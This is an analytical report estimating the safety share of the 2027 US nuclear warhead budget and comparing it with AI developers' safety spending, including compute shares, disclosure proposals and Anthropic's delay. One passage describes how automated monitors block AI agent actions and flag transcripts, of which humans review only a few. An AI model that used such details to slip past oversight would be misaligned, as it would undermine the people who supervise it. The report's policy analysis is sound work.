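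The test is also biased toward reliability. It is a version of the incremental method, so it counts any work with two purposes as reliability, even if that work regularly finds hazards. Under the stand-alone method, the question is instead whether the government would still do the work if nobody cared whether the weapons exploded on command. A country that kept its weapons but never intended to fire them would have no reason for flight tests, but it would still want to know whether the explosive inside them was becoming unstable. Examining the explosive is therefore a joint cost, because the government would do it for either purpose alone.

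Most surveillance is probably reliability work. Its sample size suits reliability much better than safety, and flight tests provide little evidence about how a weapon behaves in a fire. But the U.S. Department of Energy requires surveillance to include safety and use control components, so some of it should count as safety spending.

### Faster production and weaker oversight

NNSA's leaders now openly put more emphasis on production. In April 2026 its administrator, Brandon Williams, told Congress that the agency would no longer define itself solely as a scientific steward of the stockpile and would be "focused on weapons production" at speed. He argued that Russia and China had made this urgent, and that decades of underinvestment had left the plants unable to meet demand. Williams (2026) set a goal of producing at least 100 plutonium pits at Los Alamos by the end of 2028. The agency has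 also changed the name of its Stockpile Sustainment office to Stockpile Operations. In *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*, the Federation of American Scientists interprets the new name as a sign of the same shift.

The Department of Energy is rewriting its rules at the same time. Its Project Velocity initiative covers roughly 80 department orders, including rules on safety, construction and oversight. By August 2026 the department had revised or canceled about 58 directives and renamed the project the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

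Officials argue that the old rules wasted time without making anyone safer. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) cites three decades of outside reviews that criticized the complexity of the directives. The department also promises to keep strong protections for workers and the public. Wilden's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* reports a similar argument from the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, who said that officials had often written rules in response to a particular incident and later found them politically hard to remove. Thom Mason of Los Alamos added that the changes would last only if the laboratories also protected workers, the public and nuclear materials.

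Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Tri-Valley CAREs' *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* credits the improvement in safety at weapons sites to rules that followed past incidents. Both sides could be right, since some rules may have outlived the hazards that led to them, while others may be the only reason a hazard seems to have gone away. Each rule therefore has to be examined separately, ideally by a reviewer who has no production target.

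In an April 2026 letter to the energy secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained that the Department of Energy had stopped using its established system for comments on draft directives. The board had also asked for a memorandum on eliminating the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, but had not received it.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in July that it had been formally denied access eight times in six months. In January it had reported no formal denials. It described the denials as part of the most significant access problems in its history. NNSA had excluded the board's staff from a regular call about safety and had begun to redact reports from the Nevada site. It had also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions at Pantex from the rules that require a site to analyze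 its hazards and commit to controls. In March NNSA paused its cooperation with the board's review of the Pantex electrical testers while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in November that the dispute over Nevada was still going on.

Department officials argued in a March memorandum that the board is an advisory body, that the law excludes the safety of nuclear weapons from its functions, and that draft rules are confidential. The board replied that the sentence after that exclusion entitles it to any information about weapons that it needs for its work. Congress had also strengthened the board's right of access after the department tried similar restrictions in 2018. The board has the better argument about access, because the law requires the secretary to provide whatever the board considers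 necessary, although the department is right that the board cannot give orders at a weapons site.

Federal supervision has also had gaps. During the lapse in government funding in fiscal 2026, NNSA sent most of its federal employees home for the first time in recent history, while its contractors continued nuclear operations, according to a separate letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026). The NNSA site managers who approve work on nuclear explosives are federal officials.

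The changes have not removed the basic standards for preventing a nuclear detonation, such as Walske's limits and the two independent safeguards. The disputed changes mostly concern radiation protection, plant safety and outsiders' ability to check the work. The savings would come first, while a rise in radiation or plant accidents might take years to show up.

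## The safety share of the US nuclear budget, calculated

No US agency publishes the share of nuclear weapons spending that goes to safety, so this report estimates it from budget lines that NNSA drew up for other purposes. The estimate starts with NNSA's warhead account because it has the most detailed public figures. It uses the fiscal year 2027 request and either counts a line in full or leaves it out. This method is crude, but readers who disagree about a line can remove it and recalculate the share.

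### Four readings of the 2027 request

The amounts come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, in which the department asks Congress for $27,441 million for the warhead account. Each reading also includes everything in the rows above it.

| Reading | Lines added ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | Share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Surety Technology (63.4) | 63.4 | 0.23% |
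| Middle | Multi-Weapon Systems (741.3); Nuclear Enterprise Assurance (121.0) | 925.7 | 3.4% |
| Broad | Safety and Environmental Operations (217.9); Secure Transportation Asset (587.1); Defense Nuclear Security (1,305.8) | 3,036.5 | 11.1% |
| Widest | The rest of Stockpile Operations (1,144.0); the rest of Stockpile Research, Technology, and Engineering (4,504.1) | 8,684.5 | 31.6% |

The widest total is 137 times the narrow one.

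Surety Technology pays for research on safety, security and use control for future warheads. Its purpose is clear, so 0.23% is the easiest of the four figures to defend, but it is also the least informative because it leaves out all the work of keeping existing weapons safe.

The Multi-Weapon Systems budget line covers work that serves several types of weapon, or that NNSA cannot charge to a particular weapon because of secrecy. It includes the code management system, studies of use control and the analysis that supports nuclear explosive safety reviews. It also pays for much of the Integrated Surety Architecture, a family of surety equipment that includes special configurations for shipping weapons.

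Nuclear Enterprise Assurance guards against subversion, such as a foreign government putting a sabotaged part into a warhead or tampering with the equipment that tests it. The Department of Energy warns that subversion could prevent authorized use of a weapon or cause unauthorized use. This budget line therefore serves both halves of the always/never rule, but only the "never" half counts as surety.

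The broad reading adds physical protection. Defense Nuclear Security employs more than 2,200 armed officers at NNSA's sites, and the Secure Transportation Asset uses federal agents and armored trucks to move weapons and nuclear material between them. These two budget lines make up 62% of the broad total. Safety and Environmental Operations is much smaller and deals with hazards at the plants, such as an accidental chain reaction in stored material.

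The widest reading adds the upkeep of each weapon type and nearly all of NNSA's weapons science. The argument for including them is that the annual assessment of the weapons depends on this work. But most of the work serves reliability, and some serves neither safety nor reliability. This reading counts as safety, for example, the whole budget of Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, a program that builds and tests prototypes to speed up the development of future weapons. That budget would more than triple to $499.2 million.

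### What the lines include besides safety

The Department of Energy lists 16 tasks for Multi-Weapon Systems in 2027. Six of them clearly concern safety or use control:

- running the logistics hub for the Integrated Surety Architecture
- maintaining and replacing its components
- maintaining and modernizing the code management systems
- studying use control systems
- designing and producing new surety features
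- analyzing the safety of work on nuclear explosives

The other ten include digital engineering tools, reports on weapon reliability, a centrifuge for testing components and support for a radar at a test range. If the money were spread evenly over the 16 tasks, $278 million of the $741 million would go to surety, and the middle reading would drop from 3.4% to 1.7%. The department does not publish the cost of each task, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

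Much of the security budget protects things other than weapons. Defense Nuclear Security guards more than 6,000 buildings and 60,000 people against threats from minor incidents to terrorism. Part of the 2027 request is for expanding the Kansas City plant, which makes nonnuclear parts. A thief could not steal a bomb or plutonium there, though the theft of secret designs would still be serious.

The transportation line overstates security spending, because NNSA would have to move warheads and components even if nobody wanted to steal them. Only the extra cost of agents, armor and escorts is a cost of security. Replacing worn-out equipment also raises the safety share temporarily. Spending on operations and equipment would grow by 48% in 2027, partly because the agency wants to replace an aircraft and is developing a new armored trailer.

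Safety and Environmental Operations arguably does not belong in the calculation, because it protects workers and the environment around the plants. This work overlaps with weapon safety mainly where workers handle plutonium. Removing the budget line reduces the safety share under the broad reading to 10.3%.

### What the lines leave out

The first three readings leave out the cost of safety features inside warhead programs. The widest reading also omits the largest of these programs, the W87-1 and W80-4, which would together receive $1,962 million in 2027. Counting all of that money as safety spending, although it also serves other purposes, would raise the broad reading to 18.2%.

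Maintaining particular weapons also involves some smaller pieces of safety work. In 2027 NNSA plans to test how the W80-1 behaves in abnormal heat, analyze the effect of static electricity on the B83 bomb, and prepare surety equipment for the W76. The department gives one total for each weapon, so an outsider cannot separate spending on this work from spending on replacement parts. The widest reading of safety spending includes this work only by counting everything else in the same budget lines.

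Several other costs are outside all four readings:

- Dismantlement ($90.8 million) includes studies to ensure that retired weapons stay safe while they wait in military storage.
- Information technology and cybersecurity ($935.0 million) protects weapon designs, among much else. Adding the whole line would raise the broad reading to 14.5%.
- The Uranium Processing Facility ($290.0 million in 2027 and $10.35 billion in all) will replace a building that does not meet modern standards for nuclear safety and security. NNSA also needs the new plant to make weapon parts.
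- Federal staff have a separate account. The Congressional Research Service puts that request at $577.1 million for 1,992 positions, which include the officials who oversee the contractors. Their salaries are not part of the warhead account.

The broad reading comes closest to surety as this report defines it, because it is the narrowest one that includes security. Its figure of 11.1% is more precise than the evidence supports. Removing Safety and Environmental Operations and the ten other tasks in Multi-Weapon Systems gives 8.6%, while keeping them and adding both warhead programs gives 18.2%. A reasonable estimate for the warhead account is therefore about 9% to 18%, and most of the money counted in the lower figure pays for guarding and transport. Spending specifically on preventing accidents is a much smaller share, but the public figures are not detailed enough to calculate it.

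### The share can fall while spending rises

The safety share also depends on which total is used. President Trump signed the annual act that funds NNSA for fiscal 2026 on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The act gave the warhead account $20,378 million. A separate 2025 law, passed through a procedure called reconciliation, had already given the account another $3,885 million outside the annual process.

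| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2026 with reconciliation money | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead account ($ million) | 19,293 | 20,378 | 24,263 | 27,441 |
| Narrow | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.1% | 0.23% |
| Middle | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Broad | 11.6% | 13.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Widest | 32.4% | 34.5% | 30.5% | 31.6% |

Between the 2026 act and the 2027 request, funding for the lines in the broad reading rises by about $364 million, or 14%, but their share of the account falls from 13.1% to 11.1% because the account as a whole grows by 35%. Almost half of that growth is for Production Modernization, which pays for new factories and equipment. NNSA wants to increase spending on plutonium work alone by $2,280 million, about six times the increase for all the lines in the broad reading. To keep their share at 13.1%, NNSA would have had to request roughly $560 million more for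 those lines.

A lower share does not necessarily mean that the weapons are less safe. The largest construction project in the request is a plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, at $1,947 million. Canceling it would raise the broad share to 11.9% without making any weapon safer. A building site with no plutonium needs far fewer guards than a working plant, so the safety costs may come later. But the same falling share could also be an early sign of trouble, if production speeds up and spending on protection does not follow.

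Including the reconciliation money in the 2026 total lowers the broad share to 11.0%, which eliminates the decline in 2027. None of the money went to the five lines that the middle and broad readings add to Surety Technology. Most went to production, and $400 million went to the warhead for a new sea-launched cruise missile. Leaving the money out is hard to justify, since NNSA expected to commit most of it during fiscal 2026.

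The narrow share, by contrast, rises. Surety Technology would grow from about $33 million to $63.4 million, which raises its share of the account by more than 40%. An official could truthfully tell Congress that the share of the budget for surety research was rising sharply, even though the share for surety as a whole had fallen by about a sixth.

Annual budget figures also differ from what NNSA spends in a year. The agency requested no new money for the sea-launched missile's warhead in 2027 because it has enough left over from earlier years to continue the work. The 2027 total therefore understates the work NNSA will do that year, which makes the safety share slightly too high.

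NNSA's plans for later years suggest that the middle share will decline. Multi-Weapon Systems and Nuclear Enterprise Assurance together would receive $862 million in 2027 and $852 million in 2031, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the agency expects its total budget to grow from $32.8 billion to $35.5 billion. Congress changes these plans every year.

### Congress has not settled the 2027 budget

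Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026, without a full-year budget. Congress passed a stopgap bill that would fund the government through December 11, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, an early draft of that bill, generally continued programs at their 2026 rate. So for now the 2026 shares are a better guide to actual funding than the 2027 ones.

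The final total could be far below the request. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved $22.07 billion for the warhead account, 20% less than NNSA requested, and pointed out that the agency still had $2.61 billion in uncommitted funds. In August the proposed 35% increase was still one of the major differences lawmakers had to resolve, according to Exchange Monitor's *Senate stopgap extends time for fiscal 2027 DOE, NNSA funding decisions*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own NNSA bill on November 12. When it released the last of its funding bills on November 16, it still described the 2027 process as incomplete.

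If Congress adopted the House total but fully funded the request for every line in the broad reading, the broad share would rise from 11.1% to 13.8%, although safety spending would not change. The actual House bill would cut many programs, but it does not cut the part of the account that contains Multi-Weapon Systems and Nuclear Enterprise Assurance. Those two lines are 3.1% of the request and would be 3.9% of the House total.

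### Measured against all nuclear forces

The warhead account is less than a third of US spending on nuclear forces, which the Congressional Budget Office put at $65.9 billion for 2025. NNSA's 2025 lines are therefore a much smaller share of that total than of the warhead account.

| Reading | 2025 amount ($ million) | Share of the warhead account | Share of all nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 35.9 | 0.19% | 0.05% |
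| Middle | 637 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Broad | 2,231 | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Widest | 6,242 | 32.4% | 9.5% |

The shares in the last column understate the national safety share because the total includes the Defense Department's costs, but the amounts leave out all its spending on guards, inspections, personnel screening and secure storage. Counting all of nuclear command, control and communications as safety would alone raise the broad figure from 3.4% to about 25%. A very low figure such as 0.05% comes from comparing one research program at one agency with the cost of the whole arsenal.

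The safety share of the warhead account is a more consistent measure, because the safety budget lines and the total come from the same agency. A proper national share would have to include the Defense Department's safety spending, which the department does not publish as a total.

### Earlier attempts to count the cost

Outside researchers have had trouble finding even the total cost of nuclear weapons. The most thorough attempt is *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz. *Atomic Audit* estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 prices, or $5.8 trillion including the expected future costs of dismantling weapons and managing waste. Deploying the weapons on aircraft, missiles and submarines accounted for more than half of the larger figure, and building the warheads accounted for 7%. The study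 had separate categories for secrecy, compensating victims and congressional oversight, but it had none for safety.

*Atomic Audit*'s category for targeting and control was about 14% of its total, which also included missile defense, air defense and cleanup. If the total includes only building, deploying and controlling the weapons, the share rises to about 19%. That matches the 19% share that the Congressional Budget Office expects for command and control over the decade from 2025.

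In 2009 Schwartz and Deepti Choubey published *Nuclear Security Spending*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They found at least $52.4 billion of nuclear spending in fiscal 2008, excluding classified programs. A little over half was for the nuclear forces themselves. The rest included missile defense, environmental and health costs, and efforts to secure nuclear material abroad. A safety program's share of spending on the forces alone would have been nearly twice its share of the full $52.4 billion. Schwartz and Choubey urged Congress to require a full accounting of nuclear spending every year.

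Congress has since obtained part of this. The law requires a regular report on the stockpile, the weapons complex, the delivery systems, and command and control. Both armed services committees proposed changes to it in 2026. The report is organized by equipment, so it can show what a missile costs but not how much of that is for safety. The House committee also asked for a briefing on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, but a briefing can't replace a set of accounts.

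Nobody keeps such accounts, partly because Congress controls money by program and site, and NNSA arranges its budget to match. An engineer who works on a strong link charges the time to a warhead program, and a guard's wages go to the site. Nobody would need to ask either of them how much of their time went to safety unless Congress wanted to know. Officials also manage weapon safety through limits on risk, and a spending total would not show whether a design met them.

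Secrecy and frequent reorganization also make the safety share hard to calculate. In 2026 two finished weapons programs moved into routine operations, so their upkeep now counts as safety spending under the widest definition. For 2027 NNSA split one research program in two and moved part of another into the new Rapid and Advanced Capabilities program. Even with a fixed definition of safety, an analyst would have to recalculate the figures every few years to keep them comparable.

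The best remedy would be for NNSA to sample its own records. It could ask engineers on a few programs to log their hours by purpose for a year, with a separate category for work that serves both safety and reliability. This would show the size of the joint costs, which nobody outside the government can estimate now, though it would not remove them.

### Other nuclear states

A comparable share cannot be calculated for any other country, because none publishes budget lines as detailed as NNSA's. Britain reports spending on its nuclear enterprise as a whole, which includes submarines that carry no nuclear weapons. France gives its parliament a total for deterrence but does not list spending on warhead safety separately. Russia and China disclose much less, and Israel does not officially acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons.

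Even with better figures, a British safety share would be hard to compare with the American one. American and British teams are working together on the W93 and on a parallel British warhead, so the United States may be paying for some of the research that makes the British weapon safe.

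## What AI developers spend on safety

No AI developer is known to publish the share of its total spending that goes to safety. The closest figure covers only computing power. Anthropic estimated that its safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). As with the nuclear shares, the percentage depends on what the company counted as safety and what total it divided by.

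### Six kinds of safety work

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a huge set of examples. They do not write the resulting behavior line by line, so the model may act in ways they did not intend. People may also use the model to do harm, or steal its weights and run it without restrictions. Safety spending pays for work that makes these problems less likely, but most of this work also helps the company in other ways.

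| Work | How it reduces danger | How else it helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Finds ways to make models do what people intend | Makes models more useful |
| Interpretability | Investigates how a model arrives at its outputs | Helps engineers find faults |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network | Show what the model can do |
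| Misuse safeguards | Block harmful requests | Reduce lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Monitoring of models in use | Catches harmful actions | Catches expensive mistakes |
| Protection of weights | Keeps thieves from copying the model | Protects a trade secret |

A narrow total would include only alignment research and interpretability, while a broad one would include all six.

Some of this work requires spending mostly on salaries, and some mostly on compute. Anthropic analyzed over a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026 and found that a live monitoring system had blocked about one action in 47,000. Another system reviews what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but people examine only the 50 or so most urgent. These figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's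 disclosures. Computers do nearly all of this monitoring, so a count of safety staff would leave out most of its cost.

Safety work can be measured as a share of a company's total spending, its research and development spending, its compute or its staff. Total spending includes the cost of serving customers, so the safety share falls when a product becomes popular, even if safety work stays the same. Using research and development spending compares safety research more directly with the research that makes models more capable.

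Compute is the easiest of the four for an outsider to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The research group Epoch AI already estimates from outside how much compute five large developers use for research and for running their models, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method. But outsiders still need each company to disclose how much of its research is for safety.

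The share of compute used for safety also understates safety work. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that this share does not measure the whole effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. If a fifth of a company's researchers worked on safety and used 6% of its research compute, the staff share would be more than three times the compute share.

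### How the choice changes Anthropic's share

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Combining these amounts with the 6% figure requires an assumption about how Anthropic divides its compute between research and serving customers.

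*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example that can serve as that assumption. Larsen and Dean wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the example, a developer uses 68% of its compute for research and development and 4% for classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse. The table applies these percentages to Anthropic's figures to illustrate the method, and does not estimate the company's actual budget.

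| What counts as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Research and development compute | 6% |
| Safety research | All compute | 4.1% |
| Safety research | Revenue | 2.2% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8.1% |
| Safety research, misuse classifiers and a tenth of capabilities research | All compute | 14.5% |

The tenth in the last row is an arbitrary fraction representing training that makes models both safer and more useful. The highest share is more than six times the lowest. None of the rows includes salaries or the cost of protecting model weights.

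The safety share also depends on which week is measured. Training a large model can occupy much of a developer's compute for months, and the safety share would be lower then than between training runs. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such measurements, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

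### Filings, test reports and outside counts

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The cover does not specify an amount of money for this duty, so a company could meet it with a large or small safety budget.

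The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed all of Anthropic's S-1 filing, and none of the ten main points he listed is a figure for safety spending. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to sound like an ordinary business, so the tone of a filing is weak evidence of what it spends.

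Developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model and the results. These can include how often the model helped with a dangerous request, but usually not how many people worked on the tests or what the tests cost. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has independent experts grade the leading companies for its AI Safety Index. The grades cover areas such as risk assessment and governance, and can't be converted into a share of spending.

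Staff counts are rare and soon out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees at the time, so the remaining group was less than 2% of its staff. Kokotajlo had left the company as a critic, and his count did not cover people working on everyday misuse.

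Safety's share of AI research as a whole is usually measured by counting publications. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory classified about 2% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 as safety research. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave a range of 1% to 3% in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). These estimates suggest that few researchers work on safety, but they reveal little about spending, because they count a paper by two students the same as one that required a huge training run and omit research that companies don't publish.

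### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it was 20% of a fixed amount of compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its capacity every year. If the team received 20 units each year, its share would fall to 10% in the second year and 2.5% in the fourth. OpenAI also did not make clear whether the 20% was for each year or for all four together. If the 20 units were spread evenly over four years, the team would receive five units a year, and its share in the fourth year would be about 0.6%.

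Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his colleagues had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors.

Outsiders could not check the promise while it was in force, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured or how much the team was using. The public learned of the shortfall only from people who had left or were willing to talk to reporters.

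### One third of research budgets

In the best-known proposal for a fixed share, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They cited the stakes and wanted safety funding to be comparable to capabilities funding, but they did not calculate how much safety the money would buy.

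No major developer is known to have adopted the target. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of it, but the figures are not directly comparable. The target applies to budgets, which include salaries, and "ethical use" may cover work that Anthropic did not count as safety.

A safety share can also reach one third with only a modest increase in safety research. Larsen and Dean describe a slowdown in which their imaginary developer cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises safety research from 4% to 11%, and moves most of the freed compute to serving customers. Safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%. If the developer made the same cut but left safety research at 4%, the share would still almost triple, to 17%. That increase would not reflect any additional safety research, though doing less capabilities research might well make the world safer.

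### Proposals and laws in 2026

Most recent proposals concern compute and aim to slow AI development as well as pay for safety. In August the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of tentative ideas for American regulation, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter about pacing development. The group's proposals include minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

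A minimum share can be enforced only if someone can measure it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute, and outside auditors to check the reports. He argues that almost any restriction on AI development would fail without such checks, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

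Under the fuller version of Dean and Larsen's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a company would log every job on its computers, classify each one as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly selected research projects that it had not classified as capabilities work, so that readers could judge whether the classification was fair. The figures would first appear in the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

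Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That accuracy may be good enough to enforce a limit on capabilities research, which uses most of a developer's compute, but it is much less useful for measuring safety research. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, an auditor could not tell a developer that uses 4% of its compute for safety from one that uses none.

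*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post from November, proposes that developers would have to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time a model reached 205 on ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capability, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in 2026, scores 169 on the index. The 25% comes from nuclear power plants, where ptd puts safety at 20% to 30% of construction costs.

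The threshold of 205 is based on a comparison of the Chernobyl accident with the most harmful AI attack so far. ptd puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3 billion to $6 billion for the attack, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. A rise of 36 points is then 7.2 doublings, or about 147 times the danger, which is roughly the ratio between the two damage estimates. ptd admits that the doubling assumption is inaccurate. If danger doubled every ten points instead, the same reasoning would put the threshold near 240.

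Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a formal model to study where extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, a company divides compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Shifting compute from customers to safety early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one version, and from 75% to 51% in a more pessimistic one. Committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside in the model, unless that research also makes AI more capable.

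These results depend on an assumption about how much safety research reduces risk, and nobody has measured that effect. The model is therefore more useful for comparing sources of compute than for choosing a percentage.

No known law in force sets a safety share or requires developers to disclose one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but not their safety budgets. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give the people responsible for managing serious risks appropriate staff, money and compute, but doesn't specify a percentage. According to the news site Transformer, the three main bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work as one way to slow development,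 according to EconoTimes, but is not known to have pledged a share.

### Training that serves two purposes

A newly trained language model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers correct this with further training, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI tested this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, an earlier model with more than 100 times as many weights. Models trained this way also gave truthful answers more often and produced somewhat less toxic text.

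Training OpenAI's models to follow instructions made them both safer and easier to sell, so the cost of that training is a joint cost. Under the incremental method used in the nuclear examples, almost none of it counts as safety spending, because OpenAI would have wanted a model that follows instructions anyway. Nearly all of it counts under the stand-alone method, because a developer that cared only about safety would need the same training.

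In this case the amount in dispute was small. The additional training of the largest model took about 65 units of compute, about 1.8% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. Developers now spend far more on this stage, so how they classify it could have a much larger effect on their safety share.

OpenAI reported that it spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". By its own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the previous model to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. The first improvement is mainly about safety, but customers would also pay for greater accuracy. OpenAI did not report how much of the six months went to each, and probably could not have separated them.

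If regulators required a high safety share, companies would have an incentive to exploit this ambiguity. A developer could raise its safety share from 6% to one third of research compute without doing anything new, by relabeling about 29% of its capabilities research as safety. Some of the relabeling would be defensible, because much of that research does make models more reliable.

Larsen and Dean guard against this by counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach. They would rather classify harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as something else, because companies will describe their work to fit the rules. Their definition still doesn't count narrow safety work as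 capabilities research, so that a company under a limit can use its remaining compute to make models safer.

Larsen and Dean's rule makes sense as a way to slow AI development, but it produces a low estimate of safety spending. Suppose researchers build a tool to detect deception in a model, and it also helps engineers fix faults in training. The incremental method would count the tool as safety because the company built it only to detect deception, while Larsen and Dean's rule would count it as capabilities. A developer that published only Larsen and Dean's measure could be doing a good deal of useful safety work that its safety share left out.

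### The cost of waiting

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

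A delay like this may cost a developer more than all of its safety research. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. If all of its revenue growth came six weeks late, its revenue would be about 16% lower at any given time, or roughly $2.7 billion less in a quarter of that size. This estimate is certainly too high, because the company can keep improving and selling its existing models during the delay. But even a tenth of it, about $270 million, would exceed the roughly $180 million a quarter that safety research costs in the illustration above.

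None of this would appear as safety spending, just as a Trident missile's loss of a warhead or some range would not appear in the Navy's accounts. The delay might lower the measured safety share if the company used the idle compute to serve more customers. Part of the cost may also go toward something other than safety, since better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets too.

An expensive delay does not necessarily reduce risk by much. Smaller-scale research continued during the six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. A delay is more useful if the company spends it fixing problems that would otherwise have carried over into the next model, but no one can tell from its length alone whether the company did so.

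Anthropic announced two other measures with similar hidden costs. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. An accountant could count the salaries of the engineers working on the filters as safety spending. The sales the company gives up during the pause are probably a larger cost, but they would show up only as lower revenue.

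## Whether the nuclear share is a benchmark for AI

Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute falls between two of the shares calculated for the US warhead account, 3.4% and 11.1%. There seems to be no published argument for judging AI budgets by nuclear ones, and without one, these figures don't show that the company devotes about as large a share to safety as a responsible nuclear weapons program does.

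### Comparisons people have made

The closest attempt at such a benchmark is *Safety Spending at Scale*, a web article about AI safety funding. It says that nuclear safety spending rose from about 1% of "capabilities spend" in the decade after 1945 to a peak of about 20% after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. These figures are unreliable because the article gives no source for them, combines weapons with power plants, and appears to be largely machine-written.

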